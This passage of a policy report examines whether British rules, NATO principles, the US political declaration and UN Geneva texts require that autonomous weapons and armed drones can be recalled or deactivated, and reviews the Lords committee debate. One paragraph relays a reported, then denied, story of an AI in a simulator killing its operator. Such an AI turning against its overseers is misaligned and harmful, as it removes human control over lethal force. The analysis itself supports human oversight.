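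- There are fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The exception covers weapons that find their own targets, so drafting it meant considering some of the same dangers that concern critics of autonomous weapons. It requires two automatic safeguards. A submunition that finds nothing to attack should destroy itself, and if that fails, it should become unable to explode, for instance because its battery has run out.

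A rocket might release eight 6-kilogram attack drones over a battlefield. If the drones count as explosive submunitions, which is arguable, Britain could not legally possess a design without self-deactivation. A design with both safeguards could meet the exception. Even then, the rule would not require anyone to be able to recall the drones, because the two safeguards deal with explosives left on the ground, not with a civilian who arrives while a drone is still searching. The rule also shows that states can write precise technical requirements for shutting a weapon down when they agree on the danger.

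### Military drones and pilots who cannot intervene

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulates British military flying, including drones. Its regulatory article on uncrewed aircraft, *RA 1600*, defines autonomous operations as those in which an aircraft flies "without the RP [remote pilot] being able to intervene". The definition excludes emergency procedures, so it doesn't cover a drone that flies itself home after losing its radio link.

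The MAA permits such operations in every category of military drone, provided procedures cover whatever the pilot is not directly controlling, including a lost link. It also allows weapons in every category, though most need a special purpose clearance, a temporary permission for a particular situation and airspace.

| Category | Take-off weight | Distance from pilot | Weapons | Flight without possible intervention |
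|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Under 25 kg | Normally within sight | With special clearance | Allowed with procedures |
| Specific S1 | Under 25 kg | Beyond sight, up to 2 km | With special clearance | Allowed with procedures |
| Specific S2 | Any | Beyond sight, any distance | With special clearance | Allowed with procedures |
| Certified | Any | Beyond sight, any distance | Allowed | Allowed with procedures |

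The MAA lists weapons and autonomous operations as separate options and does not say that a drone may have only one. It therefore does not automatically rule out an armed drone that its pilot cannot recall, though such a drone would still need legal approval and whatever human involvement the 2022 policy requires. The special clearance gives the MAA a chance to object. For a small drone, the applicant must record a judgement that the benefits outweigh any increased risk to life, and a reviewer could ask how a recall link would change that judgement.

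The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1604* has more detailed rules for the Specific S1 category. It uses "shall" for regulations and "should" for accepted ways of complying with them, and puts guidance under a separate heading. Under its rule on lost links, the officer responsible "should" ensure that procedures exist to maintain "safe flight (or safe termination)", keep the drone away from other aircraft and allow its recovery.

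This leaves the operator to choose what the drone does. It could circle, return to a set point, or land or crash somewhere empty. Operators can lose the ability to send a stop command even without enemy jamming. The AAIB, Britain's civil air accident investigation body, investigated a case at Lydd Airport in February 2025 in which a civil-registered drone's control unit lost power. The drone flew in a holding pattern until the crew established emergency communications and flew it back. The power failed when someone disconnected a laptop from the unit's power network, which isolated the backup supply. Poor cable labelling and the backup's limited endurance contributed to the loss of the link.

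Circling was a safe response for that drone. A search weapon that kept attacking vehicles while it circled would endanger civilians on the ground, even if other aircraft were safe. The lost-link rule covers recovery and separation from other aircraft, but does not mention whether a weapon may continue an attack. A sensible unit would address this in its procedures anyway.

The guidance mentions independent flight termination systems, which end a flight even if the main controls have failed, only as an example. If a unit relies on reserved airspace to prevent collisions, its officer must set out how the drone will stay inside. The MAA suggests that the procedures might include such a system or limits on flying near the boundary. Civil rules may add to this. A small military drone should have a civil conformity marking or a design of similar standard. iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* describes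 a European standard for testing a drone's "means to terminate flight", written to support the same civil regulations. This does not establish that every drone with a marking needs a means to terminate flight, still less that every military drone does.

The same article sets out a clearer duty to halt than paragraph 91 of the directive. The responsible officer should keep risks to crews and the general public tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and "cease operations if not". This applies even if no harm is imminent or severe. But the officer can comply by keeping drones on the ground, so this too is a duty to withdraw, and it doesn't mention a means of stopping a drone in flight.

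The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) does not require an aviation duty holder for these small drones, although the 2022 policy relies on duty holders to refuse systems they cannot adequately control. Instead, a unit nominates a responsible officer of at least lieutenant colonel's rank or equivalent. The MAA expects that this officer may have limited or no aviation experience, and provides briefings for those who need them. If nobody in the unit knows to ask for a recall link, the drone's designers may be the only people who have considered one.

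### Safety standards and workplace law

JSP 936 refers to two Defence Standards, the MOD's technical and contractual standards, for software safety. It names Defence Standard 00-055, which covers the safety of programmable elements, as the primary standard for software. The only AI technique this standard currently addresses is machine learning, so teams using other techniques may have to develop extra safety measures. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for whole systems, and paragraph 23 treats it as relevant because AI always operates within a larger system. Paragraph 23 does not mention a stop control under either standard.

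Where the UK Ministry of Defence is exempt from British safety legislation, the 2022 policy commits it to achieving outcomes that are, so far as practicable, at least as good as those the legislation requires.

Some civil rules require stop controls. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers in Great Britain to provide, where appropriate, accessible controls that bring equipment to a safe condition, and emergency stops where the ordinary control is not enough. Remote-controlled vehicles that are dangerous when moving must stop automatically if they leave their control range. The defence secretary can exempt the armed forces in the interests of national security, and the regulations do not apply to forces at war overseas.

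These regulations give the reviewer of the uncrewed ammunition vehicle a better argument than paragraph 125 of the directive, at least for training in Britain. If a 1.5-tonne vehicle drives itself around soldiers on a range in Wales, it is hard to argue that a stop control isn't "appropriate". The company could reply that a vehicle that drives itself isn't remote-controlled. That might exempt it from the rule about control range, but not from the general rule. Once the Army has a stop control for training, removing it before deployment would cost money and need a good reason.

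The argument doesn't transfer well to weapons. A missile in flight has no safe state comparable to that of a parked vehicle, and its user intends it to do harm. Any requirement to recall a missile has to come mainly from the law of armed conflict or from the approval of that particular weapon.

### How a safety case can make a stop control compulsory

A safety case is the usual way of turning general safety duties into requirements for a particular machine. The Military Aviation Authority describes an air system safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe and that its users are flying it safely. The team identifies what could go wrong and provides evidence that the risk is acceptable. If the argument relies on a stop control, the system must have one that works.

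Suppose the Army wants to fly a 150-kilogram surveillance drone on a range next to a town. The figures in this example are invented. In the larger drone categories, the team must propose a safety target, which here is that the drone leaves the range on no more than 1 in 100,000 flights. The radio link fails on 1 flight in 500, and the autopilot then brings the drone back 98 times out of 100. The drone would therefore leave the range on 1 flight in 25,000, four times the target rate.

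The team then adds a separate radio receiver that lets a safety officer cut the engine and release a parachute. If it works in 95 per cent of the remaining cases, the drone leaves the range on 1 flight in 500,000, well within the target. The argument for approving the flight now depends on the receiver and would not hold if it were broken, so the operating instructions should require a test before every take-off. This drone must therefore have a termination system, even though no regulation requires one for drones in general.

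The 95 per cent figure holds only if the receiver is independent of the main link. If they share an antenna, whatever disables one may also disable the other. The reviewer would have to confirm the receiver's independence by checking the wiring and testing it with the main radio switched off.

The team could also meet the target without giving anyone a stop control. An improved autopilot that brings the drone back 996 times out of 1,000 would reduce the figure to 1 flight in 125,000. Moving the flights to a range far from any town might justify a less demanding target. A safety case can therefore require a stop control for one design but not for another that does the same job.

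For the smallest drones, an approved safety checklist can serve as the safety case, and the MAA requires neither a certificate of design nor design safety targets. These lighter requirements are reasonable for a camera drone of a few hundred grams flying over an empty field, but they offer less protection when a unit gets clearance to arm a 20-kilogram drone, unless the people granting the clearance look well beyond the checklist.

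Engineers use safety cases mainly to deal with accidents, such as an armed drone falling on a house, while lawyers and commanders deal with the harm a weapon does when it attacks. If a drone flies perfectly but destroys a bus that it has mistaken for a rocket launcher, an engineer may see a targeting error and a lawyer may see a technical fault, so each could leave the problem to the other. The project team should decide early who examines this kind of error, because this is where a recall link would be most useful.

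## What has the United Kingdom agreed internationally about deactivation?

The United Kingdom has accepted wording on deactivation internationally that its own five AI principles lack. NATO's principles for responsible AI and a political declaration led by the United States both give disengaging or deactivating a system as an example of how to respond to unintended behaviour. Neither text is legally binding. British diplomats also provisionally accepted a clause on deactivating autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva, but it is unclear whether the text that states adopted in September 2026 includes it.

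### NATO's governability principle

NATO's defence ministers, including Britain's, adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. In it, the allies commit to six principles of responsible use for the AI they develop or consider deploying. One of these, governability, requires an AI application to serve its intended function and allow appropriate interaction between people and machine. People must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when a system behaves in unintended ways.

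NATO's governability principle requires that people have some way to act when a drone behaves in unintended ways, so the drone's designers have to consider this. Paragraph 91 of the directive has no such requirement. Staff can comply with that paragraph by leaving a faulty drone in the hangar.

The words "such as" allow designers to choose steps other than an off-switch. A team might instead let the operator take manual control or shrink the drone's search area. A team might even make the weak argument that a drone nobody can reach in flight complies because the rest of the fleet can be grounded. Grounding other drones does nothing about the one that is misbehaving, but no court could reject the argument, because the principle is a political commitment.

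The MOD published its own five principles less than eight months later, without governability. The timing may partly explain the omission, since the MOD had been working on its principles for some 18 months and had probably settled their outline before NATO finished. Ministers knew of NATO's list. Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons* reports that Lord Browne of Ladyton cited the strategy's principles of lawfulness, responsibility and accountability in a House of Lords exchange in November 2021, and that the defence minister agreed with his points. Its account of the exchange does not mention governability.

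### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and the United Kingdom endorsed it that November. Under its safeguard on failures, which closely resembles NATO's, states should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to respond when deployed systems show unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating them.

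The declaration is not legally binding either, and it uses "should". It covers military AI in general, so it applies to a headquarters' target-recognition software as well as to an armed drone. The software is easier to deactivate because staff can close the program. For the drone, a British official who endorsed the declaration in good faith would have to ask how anyone could respond to a fault during a six-hour flight.

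Both texts tie the response to unintended behaviour, so they may not cover an attack that should be stopped for another reason. Suppose a search weapon correctly identifies a rocket launcher and begins to attack it, and a bus full of civilians then parks beside the launcher. The weapon is behaving as its designers intended, so neither governability nor the declaration's safeguard clearly applies, although the law of armed conflict may require the commander to call off the attack. If the weapon instead mistakes the bus for a launcher, both texts apply on any ordinary reading, even if testers had predicted that it would make this mistake one time in 50.

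A team that fitted a recall link because of NATO's principle could use it in either case. But a team that fitted only a fault detector, which shuts the weapon down when its sensors disagree, could argue that it had complied, even though the detector would not react to the parked bus.

### Is paragraph 109 right about NATO?

In paragraph 109 of the directive, the UK Ministry of Defence describes its ethical principles as "closely aligned with and complementary to" NATO's. The two lists compare as follows:

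| British principle | Nearest NATO principle |
|---|---|
| Human-centricity | None |
| Responsibility | Responsibility and accountability |
| Understanding | Explainability and traceability |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Bias mitigation |
| Reliability | Reliability |
| None, though both British documents deal with law separately | Lawfulness |
| None | Governability |

Four of the five British principles have a close NATO counterpart, so "closely aligned" is fair overall. "Complementary" is harder to interpret. If it means that each list supplies what the other lacks, British teams should follow governability as well as their own five principles. But the MOD does not tell them to. Paragraph 109 does not use "must" or "should" about NATO's principles, and it appears in a section on working with allies.

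The missing heading would matter little if the directive's detailed rules covered the same ground. They cover most of it:

| Part of governability | Matching paragraphs of the directive | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate interaction between people and machine | 119 and 122 on designing around users; 125 on dividing functions | Little |
| Detecting unintended consequences | 82 and 141 before use; 179 and 180 in service | A stated response to a bad reading |
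| Avoiding unintended consequences | 75 on bounds; 78 on unexpected inputs; 150 on architecture | Little, though automatic measures can satisfy all three |
| Taking steps when behaviour is unintended | 91 on taking a system out of use | A means of disengaging or deactivating a system during use |

Paragraph 150 of the directive comes closest to filling the last gap. The design of an AI component must protect against the failure modes found in the hazard analysis, and teams should also consider mitigations for AI failure in the wider system around the component. On the uncrewed ammunition vehicle, one such mitigation would be a radio-controlled brake that works independently of the learned model. A reviewer could therefore cite paragraph 150 to show that the team should have considered a mitigation outside the AI, and NATO's governability principle to show what kind.

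The directive also describes "resilience" as an AI's ability to manage and recover from failure. The MOD says that resilience is related to reliability but that the 2022 policy left it out. However, resilience is a property of the software, and a person may still need to interrupt resilient software when it has a fault it cannot detect.

Paragraph 109 is therefore right that the British rules match NATO's principle on detecting and avoiding problems. It overstates the match on intervening once a problem has appeared, because the British rules include the duty to withdraw a system but not the ability to intervene that NATO's principle describes.

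### When allies share AI

The difference could matter when British forces use an ally's AI. Paragraph 113 requires the British RAISO to be satisfied, through people working at local level, that foreign AI meets the 2022 policy. The check includes a statement of ethical assurance but does not expressly include NATO's principles, so an allied drone without a recall link could pass if the human involvement seemed appropriate to the context.

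When Britain shares its own AI, the RAISO "should" be satisfied "as far as possible" that the partner would use it in line with British policy. The MOD acknowledges that partners may not do so. An ally that took governability seriously might also refuse a British drone because it had no recall link. The supplier would then have to add one for export, even though the British Army had not asked for it.

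NATO may settle some of this through its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which the MOD supports. The board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when the MOD wrote the directive, and the results are to inform the restricted guidance in Part 2 and future versions of Part 1. If the standard includes a test of governability, it could give British project teams a version of the deactivation wording that engineers can check, for example by measuring how long an operator needs to halt a system. This is probably the quickest way for the deactivation wording to enter British rules, since the directive is due for review and the MOD can amend it without an Act of Parliament or a treaty.

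### British papers on human control

The United Kingdom has presented its position on autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of governmental experts, open to all parties, has done most of the work on autonomous weapons.

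In a 2018 paper for the group, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, the United Kingdom argued that human control should extend across a weapon's whole life and targeting cycle. Commanders, lawyers, engineers and operators each exercise some of that control, and the final decision to attack is only one of many points of contact between human and machine. A 2020 paper, *The Human Role in Autonomous Warfare*, developed the same approach, with the kind of control depending on the context. The 2022 policy's standard of context-appropriate human involvement came from this approach.

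The approach has merit, because a badly chosen target or poor training data can do harm that no operator could correct in the last few seconds. But it also makes any single measure look dispensable. If human control is the sum of 20 measures, a project team can defend removing the recall link by pointing to the other 19. The link is harder to replace than most, because it is one of the few measures that work after launch, when people may have new information.

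In 2022 and 2023 Britain joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea in submitting two proposals to the group, first a set of principles and good practices and then draft articles. Both proposals based their rules on existing IHL. Britain thus showed that it was willing to discuss specific rules for autonomous weapons, provided they elaborated the law it already accepted.

### The deactivation clause in the Geneva draft

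GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, contains the most explicit wording on deactivation that Britain has gone along with in Geneva. It records formulations on which the group had "provisionally found consensus", on the usual condition that nothing was agreed until everything was. Under one measure, states should ensure that lethal autonomous weapon systems "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for destroying, deactivating or neutralising themselves.

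This clause is broader than NATO's principle in one respect, because it does not depend on unintended behaviour. If the state chose that option, somebody would have to be able to switch the weapon off in time even when it was working perfectly. "Timely" is vague but useful. For a weapon that searches for half an hour, a command that took 20 minutes to arrive would plainly be too slow, while one that took 20 seconds would probably be fast enough.

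The words "and/or" weaken the clause considerably, because a state could satisfy it with a self-destruct mechanism and no means of human intervention. Such a mechanism would prevent the half-hour search weapon from being left unexploded if it found no target, but would not protect a bus that arrived at minute 20. Britain already requires both self-destruction and self-deactivation in the narrow class of submunitions exempt from its cluster munitions ban, so this option would have added little that was new to it in principle.

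The clause also used the word "should", which made it only a recommendation. Under the draft, states "must" take its measures into account when designing, developing and using these weapons. A designer would therefore have had to consider deactivation but could have decided against it, much as British staff must consider the directive's recommendations.

Other measures in the same list would have tightened the British standard more, including limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The 2022 policy names none of these. Under another measure, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. For example, a weapon confined to one valley could not start searching the next one on its own.

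The draft also covered more weapons than Britain's promise about "fully autonomous" ones. It described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. The Geneva measures would therefore apply to the half-hour search weapon, which Britain's promise does not cover if the preset limits count as appropriate human involvement.

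### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to a machine-made transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report included a description of the weapons, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, but he did not mention deactivation.

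In a transcript of the United Nations recording of the group's last day, Turkey commented on paragraph 36D of the near-final text, which it understood to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised. In December, the measure on mission parameters was item C and deactivation was item D, so the list had evidently changed, but it is unclear from the new lettering whether the deactivation measure had been moved or removed. Turkey also listed several paragraphs containing the word "must", but not paragraph 36. The list was not exhaustive, but the omission is consistent with the measures in paragraph 36 having remained recommendations.

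Delegations cut a good deal of the text at the end. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. It says the final version omits earlier references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list deactivation among the parts that were removed or the parts that were kept.

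Losing the reference to design and development would be serious even if the deactivation clause remained, because a user cannot add a recall link to a missile on the morning of an attack. A state could treat the clause as advice to operators, who might have no weapon with a deactivation function to choose. The loss of reliability, explainability and traceability is also striking for NATO members, because all three are in the alliance's principles. Britain accepted a weaker text with 127 other parties than it had already accepted with its allies, which is common when a single party can block agreement.

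Before the group adopted the report, the chair recorded the group's understanding of the description of an autonomous weapon. Whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon that selects its own targets from a class, such as rocket launchers, is covered. A weapon is not covered where the people planning an attack have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of vehicles. A ship's defensive system that can fire automatically would therefore presumably be covered even while its crew keeps it in manual mode.

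Britain's delegate told the preparatory meeting that Britain "warmly welcomes" the report, called it a significant milestone and said that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the subject. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the results, kept the consensus and drew on legal, military and technical expertise. The delegate did not ask for a treaty, oppose one or mention deactivation. Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, while Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Britain also leaves the form of control to be settled case by case, but it requires the result to be meaningful human control, and others can at least question its choices against that standard.

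### From opposing a treaty to preparing an instrument

At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, the parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. The experts are also to recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but Britain was not one of them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose a softer verb, reported as "develop" in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* and as "elaborate" by CNA.

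Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, confirmed in a parliamentary answer that the United Kingdom had joined this consensus. According to UA.News, citing the UK Defence Journal, the group must consider how existing IHL applies to the weapons, what measures are needed to implement it, and whether states should codify or develop the law. Pollard also promised "legal, safety and control safeguards" for British autonomous weapons. A deactivation function could be one of these, but Pollard did not say so in the answer as reported.

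Britain's position has changed, though the word "instrument" may exaggerate how much. In a letter to campaigners quoted by UNA-UK, an association that supports the work of the UN, the MOD once said that a binding instrument would be "counterproductive" if it hampered the legitimate development of useful technology. When Labour took office in 2024, the campaign group Article 36 urged it to drop the previous government's rhetoric against a treaty. Minor (2024), in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, wanted the new government to back negotiations through the UN General Assembly instead.

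The new government continued to work through the CCW. When Lord Coaker was asked in October 2024 whether ministers supported a treaty, his answer, published on Parallel Parliament, pointed to the expert group's existing mandate. That mandate, which Britain had agreed to in 2023, was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. In November 2024 Britain voted with 161 other states for a General Assembly resolution on the weapons. In May 2025 it helped lead a joint statement calling the CCW the best opportunity for progress. But Britain stayed silent when 42 states, including France and Germany, said that the draft rules were ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

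The General Assembly returned to the subject in October 2026, when 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons* lists the five states that voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Britain was not among them, but the report does not name the nine states that abstained.

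British ministers have gone from warning against a binding instrument to helping prepare one that might be binding. They have not conceded that the law needs to change. When asked in 2025 whether regulation was adequate, Pollard, as armed forces minister, stressed compliance with IHL, according to Westminster Brief. The new mandate lets Britain keep arguing that existing law is enough and that the instrument should only explain how to apply it. An explanatory text could still include a deactivation measure, since the group must consider what IHL requires in practice, but the measure would probably be a recommendation.

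Even a binding protocol with a strict deactivation clause would come late for weapons now being designed. The experts have until 2028, after which states would have to agree the text and ratify it. The navy expects its missile-carrying uncrewed vessels to enter service from the early 2030s. Well before any such protocol is likely to bind the United Kingdom, the vessels' engineers will have to decide how a crew on another ship can switch off automatic fire.

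## Why have Parliament and critics asked for stricter human control, and how have ministers replied?

An international rule on deactivation is years away at best, so demands for stricter control of British weapons have gone mostly to ministers. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked for human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, and campaigners want people to control each attack. Ministers say they already ensure meaningful human control, but they have refused to define autonomous weapons or set a minimum level of control during an attack. In 2026 some defence officials argued for looser rules, but the published policy did not change. Almost no one in this dispute has explicitly asked for a recall command or an off-switch.

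### The Lords committee and the government's reply

The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023, after an inquiry that ran from February to November that year, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023). Drone Wars UK, which researches and campaigns on military drones, thought the report "hardly radical". The group's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) pointed out that the committee's members all came from the core of the political and security establishment. This made their criticism hard for ministers to dismiss as hostility to weapons.

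The committee wanted the government to embed human control at all stages of a system's life, "from design to deployment", especially when a weapon selects and attacks targets. It admitted that a minimum level of human involvement is hard to set, because the right level depends on how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operator is trained, and when, where and for how long the system operates.

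In February 2024 the Ministry of Defence answered each recommendation in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). The most relevant answers were these:

| Committee's recommendation | Government's answer |
|---|---|
| Embed human control at all stages, especially in selecting and attacking targets | Already committed to this, through context-appropriate involvement across the life cycle |
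| Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | No |
| Train operators so that they can override decisions where necessary | Yes, though operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Demonstrate enough human control to comply with IHL | Weapons must comply; controls exist before, during and after use |
| Show Parliament that legal reviews work for weapons that keep learning, and set thresholds for a new review | Material changes would justify a new review; no thresholds given |
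| Lead work towards a swift international agreement | Existing law is effective; Britain will stay active in the UN talks |
| Lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Humans will keep political control of nuclear weapons; no commitment to a ban on AI |
| Give Parliament the time and information to scrutinise AI policy | Yes in principle; no new procedure |

The MOD agreed with much of the report in general terms. It also suggested that a battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than "a complex urban environment". That ranking is sensible, but it doesn't set a minimum level of human control for a commander in a city.

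The ministers' promise of political control over nuclear weapons presumably means only that a political leader decides whether to launch. The committee was also worried about the systems that inform the leader. In an interview with Army Technology, its chair, Lord Lisvane, accepted that intelligence gathered with AI may feed into such decisions, but he warned of escalation if leaders let AI make them. In the Lords debate on the report, Lord Stevens of Birmingham mentioned Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. Petrov stood between the sensors and the political leadership and could distrust a machine. Political control over the launch decision does not guarantee that anyone will be in that position.

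### The definition that ministers refused

The committee defines a weapon as fully autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force "without further intervention by an operator". A drone that attacks unless somebody recalls it would still count as fully autonomous, because it can complete the attack on its own.

The committee's definition also appears to make the Royal Navy's Phalanx system a fully autonomous weapon, in which case ministers could no longer say that Britain has none. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative member of the committee, described Phalanx in the same debate (Parallel Parliament, 2024). It defends ships at close range, and its crew can operate it manually or let it identify incoming targets and open fire by itself. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who first proposed the inquiry, told the House that the lack of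 a definition is what "allows for the assertion" that Britain neither has such weapons nor plans to develop them.

The Ministry of Defence objected that the committee's definition depends on what a system could do at one stage of its life, regardless of the controls people apply at other stages. A ban could then cover a system that its users prevent from acting autonomously. This is a fair point about Phalanx in manual mode. But the committee wanted to prohibit weapons that fail to comply with IHL, not everything it called fully autonomous, and the ministry accepted that the committee did not intend its definition as the start of a ban. The objection also looks weaker now than it did in 2024, because Britain has since joined the consensus on a UN experts' report whose description of these weapons depends on what a system can do.

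### Evidence on overriding and stopping

The committee came closest to discussing how to stop a system when it recommended that operators have the "confidence and capacity to override decisions where necessary". The MOD agreed and wrote about training, licensing and regular recertification, but did not mention the controls an operator would use. "Capacity" could include a working recall command, but in a recommendation about training it more naturally means skill. Operators who know a system's limits will notice problems sooner, but training cannot enable them to override a missile that cannot receive a signal.

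Hamilton told peers about a newspaper report, published during the inquiry, that an AI system in an American simulator trial had killed its operator and then blown itself up. The committee asked the United States about it and was told that it had never happened. Hamilton supposed that, if it had, the Americans would have withdrawn the system and sent it back to its makers. The story is too doubtful to prove anything about runaway weapons, but his instinct was to withdraw a faulty system after it failed, which would not have prevented the simulated operator's death.

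He also recalled questioning witnesses from Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for international controls on autonomous weapons. When the committee raised Phalanx, they replied that their objection did not apply to it. Hamilton pointed out that Phalanx saves sailors' lives, and warned against wanting to stop all lethal robots. The campaigners may object more to weapons that search for people or vehicles over a wide area than to automatic fire itself. If so, they disagree with the Navy less than the campaign's name suggests.

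Breeze's written evidence to the inquiry, *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence* (2023), concentrated on the information and decisions that go into targeting. Breeze argued that AI may challenge IHL there as well as in weapons that fire by themselves. An operator who can stop a drone is of limited help if headquarters, relying on software, has already decided to attack the wrong building.

### The debate of April 2024

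When the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, argued that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, so defining them would not make their use more lawful. He added that states that disregard the law could use a definition in negotiations to limit research by states that obey the law. For the same reason he rejected a swift international agreement, calling it "a gift to our adversaries".

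Lisvane was not convinced. He thought a definition could allow for future technology and would help Britain make policy and negotiate. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, said that even a provisional definition would be useful, since Parliament otherwise had to guess what the government thought. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, wanted legislation. Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, called the government's reply "tepid" and complained that the government had ignored his request for a formal way of keeping the report up to date.

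Other peers were closer to the minister's view. Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces, declared advisory roles with three companies interested in defence AI. He feared that "undue caution" would hold back useful technology, and said that the use of lethal force is already remarkably well regulated, at least in the forces of "more civilised societies". He also said that preserving the pre-eminence of human agency was perhaps the committee's most important finding. He would probably agree with the campaigners that people should decide, but he was much more confident that they already do.

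Earl Attlee supported the government's position but gave an example of why a person might need to intervene. A drone finds an enemy armoured unit parked tightly in the open, with its crews sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who has read that enemy morale is collapsing would realise that the unit has given up and should not be attacked, but the drone might recognise only tanks. Attlee then argued that a country fighting for survival would have to use fully autonomous drones anyway, because its enemy would jam the links that other drones depend on.

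Clement-Jones thought that Attlee had argued against himself, but Attlee's two points are compatible, because one explains why autonomous attack is undesirable and the other why it may be hard to prevent. Jamming is a reason to let a drone keep working when it loses its link, but not to build one without a link, since the enemy cannot jam every place all the time. On a day without jamming, the officer in Attlee's example could have called the drone off.

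The Earl of Erroll worried that treaties bind only the countries that obey them. His example was the ban on cluster munitions, which several important military powers, including an ally, never joined. He supported the ban anyway, because the weapons do so much damage after a war.

Events so far count against Minto's more specific fear that adversaries would use negotiations to constrain Britain. At the UN talks in 2026, Russia resisted new restrictions and, according to Human Rights Watch, helped to weaken the text. It evidently saw more advantage in keeping its own freedom of action. The fear also has little bearing on whether Britain should put recall links on its own drones, because the MOD could require them now without defining autonomous weapons or asking any other country to agree.

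Stevens preferred the 2023 political declaration on military AI to regulating AI as a separate class of weapon. Neither he nor Minto mentioned the declaration's example of deactivating a faulty system. No speaker asked whether an operator must be able to recall a weapon or switch it off.

Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, the spokesperson for Labour, then in opposition, suggested an agreed framework if ministers would not accept a definition. She also asked what new processes would keep humans accountable if some weapons became fully autonomous, "as seems increasingly likely". Minto replied that the MOD would publish its governance and reporting mechanisms that year, and it did so in the directive. Labour took office less than three months after the debate and kept the 2022 policy.

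### Control of the attack, or of everything around it

Minto told peers that the MOD will always have context-appropriate human involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control". Critics dispute that such involvement guarantees meaningful control. Richard Moyes of Article 36 complained in 2022 that the standard could mean almost anything. Drone Wars UK calls the MOD's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", as Computer Weekly reported in 2026, and says nobody can know how the policy will work in practice. As these complaints suggest, the MOD can cite people's involvement in design, testing, legal review and planning as human control of a weapon, even if nobody controlled the attack that went wrong.

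Suppose a search weapon goes through a design review, field trials, a legal review and a commander's planning, and each stage independently catches 80 per cent (an invented figure) of general faults, such as a tendency to mistake tractors for rocket launchers. Only 16 in every 10,000 faults would get through all four stages, which is a good argument for controls across the life cycle. The commander's time limit may make it less likely that a family drives into the search area ten minutes after launch, but if one does, none of these stages can respond, and adding a fifth before launch would not help.

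The MOD's 2024 response describes a "layered approach", in which control is shared more widely than with the person who launches the weapon. Before use, control comes from policies, risk management, tests and training. During use, people follow targeting procedures, set the system's parameters, monitor its performance and manage the battlespace. Afterwards, they report, investigate and update the system. Responsibility runs through duty holders, rules of engagement and the chain of command, and nobody can transfer it to a machine.

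This reply addresses responsibility better than it addresses control. A good chain of command can establish who chose the search area and who approved the weapon, so somebody will have to answer for the family's deaths, but that does not mean anybody could have prevented them after launch. Of the measures during use, monitoring comes closest to a power to stop the attack, but the MOD does not say what monitors can do if they see a problem. It promises commanders "effective controls or limits", and the word "or" again means that limits set in advance could replace control during the attack.

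Much of the critics' evidence comes from recent wars, and it is more mixed than they sometimes suggest. During the debate, Baroness Hodgson of Abinger cited reports that Israeli personnel spent 20 seconds considering each target that the Lavender system identified in Gaza. War on the Rocks describes an American strike on a school in Iran in which an algorithm reportedly identified the target from outdated data and the people checking it missed the error. Israel denies the allegations about its conduct, and much about both cases remains disputed. If the reports are right, people approved the targets in both cases, but their approval was a very weak safeguard.

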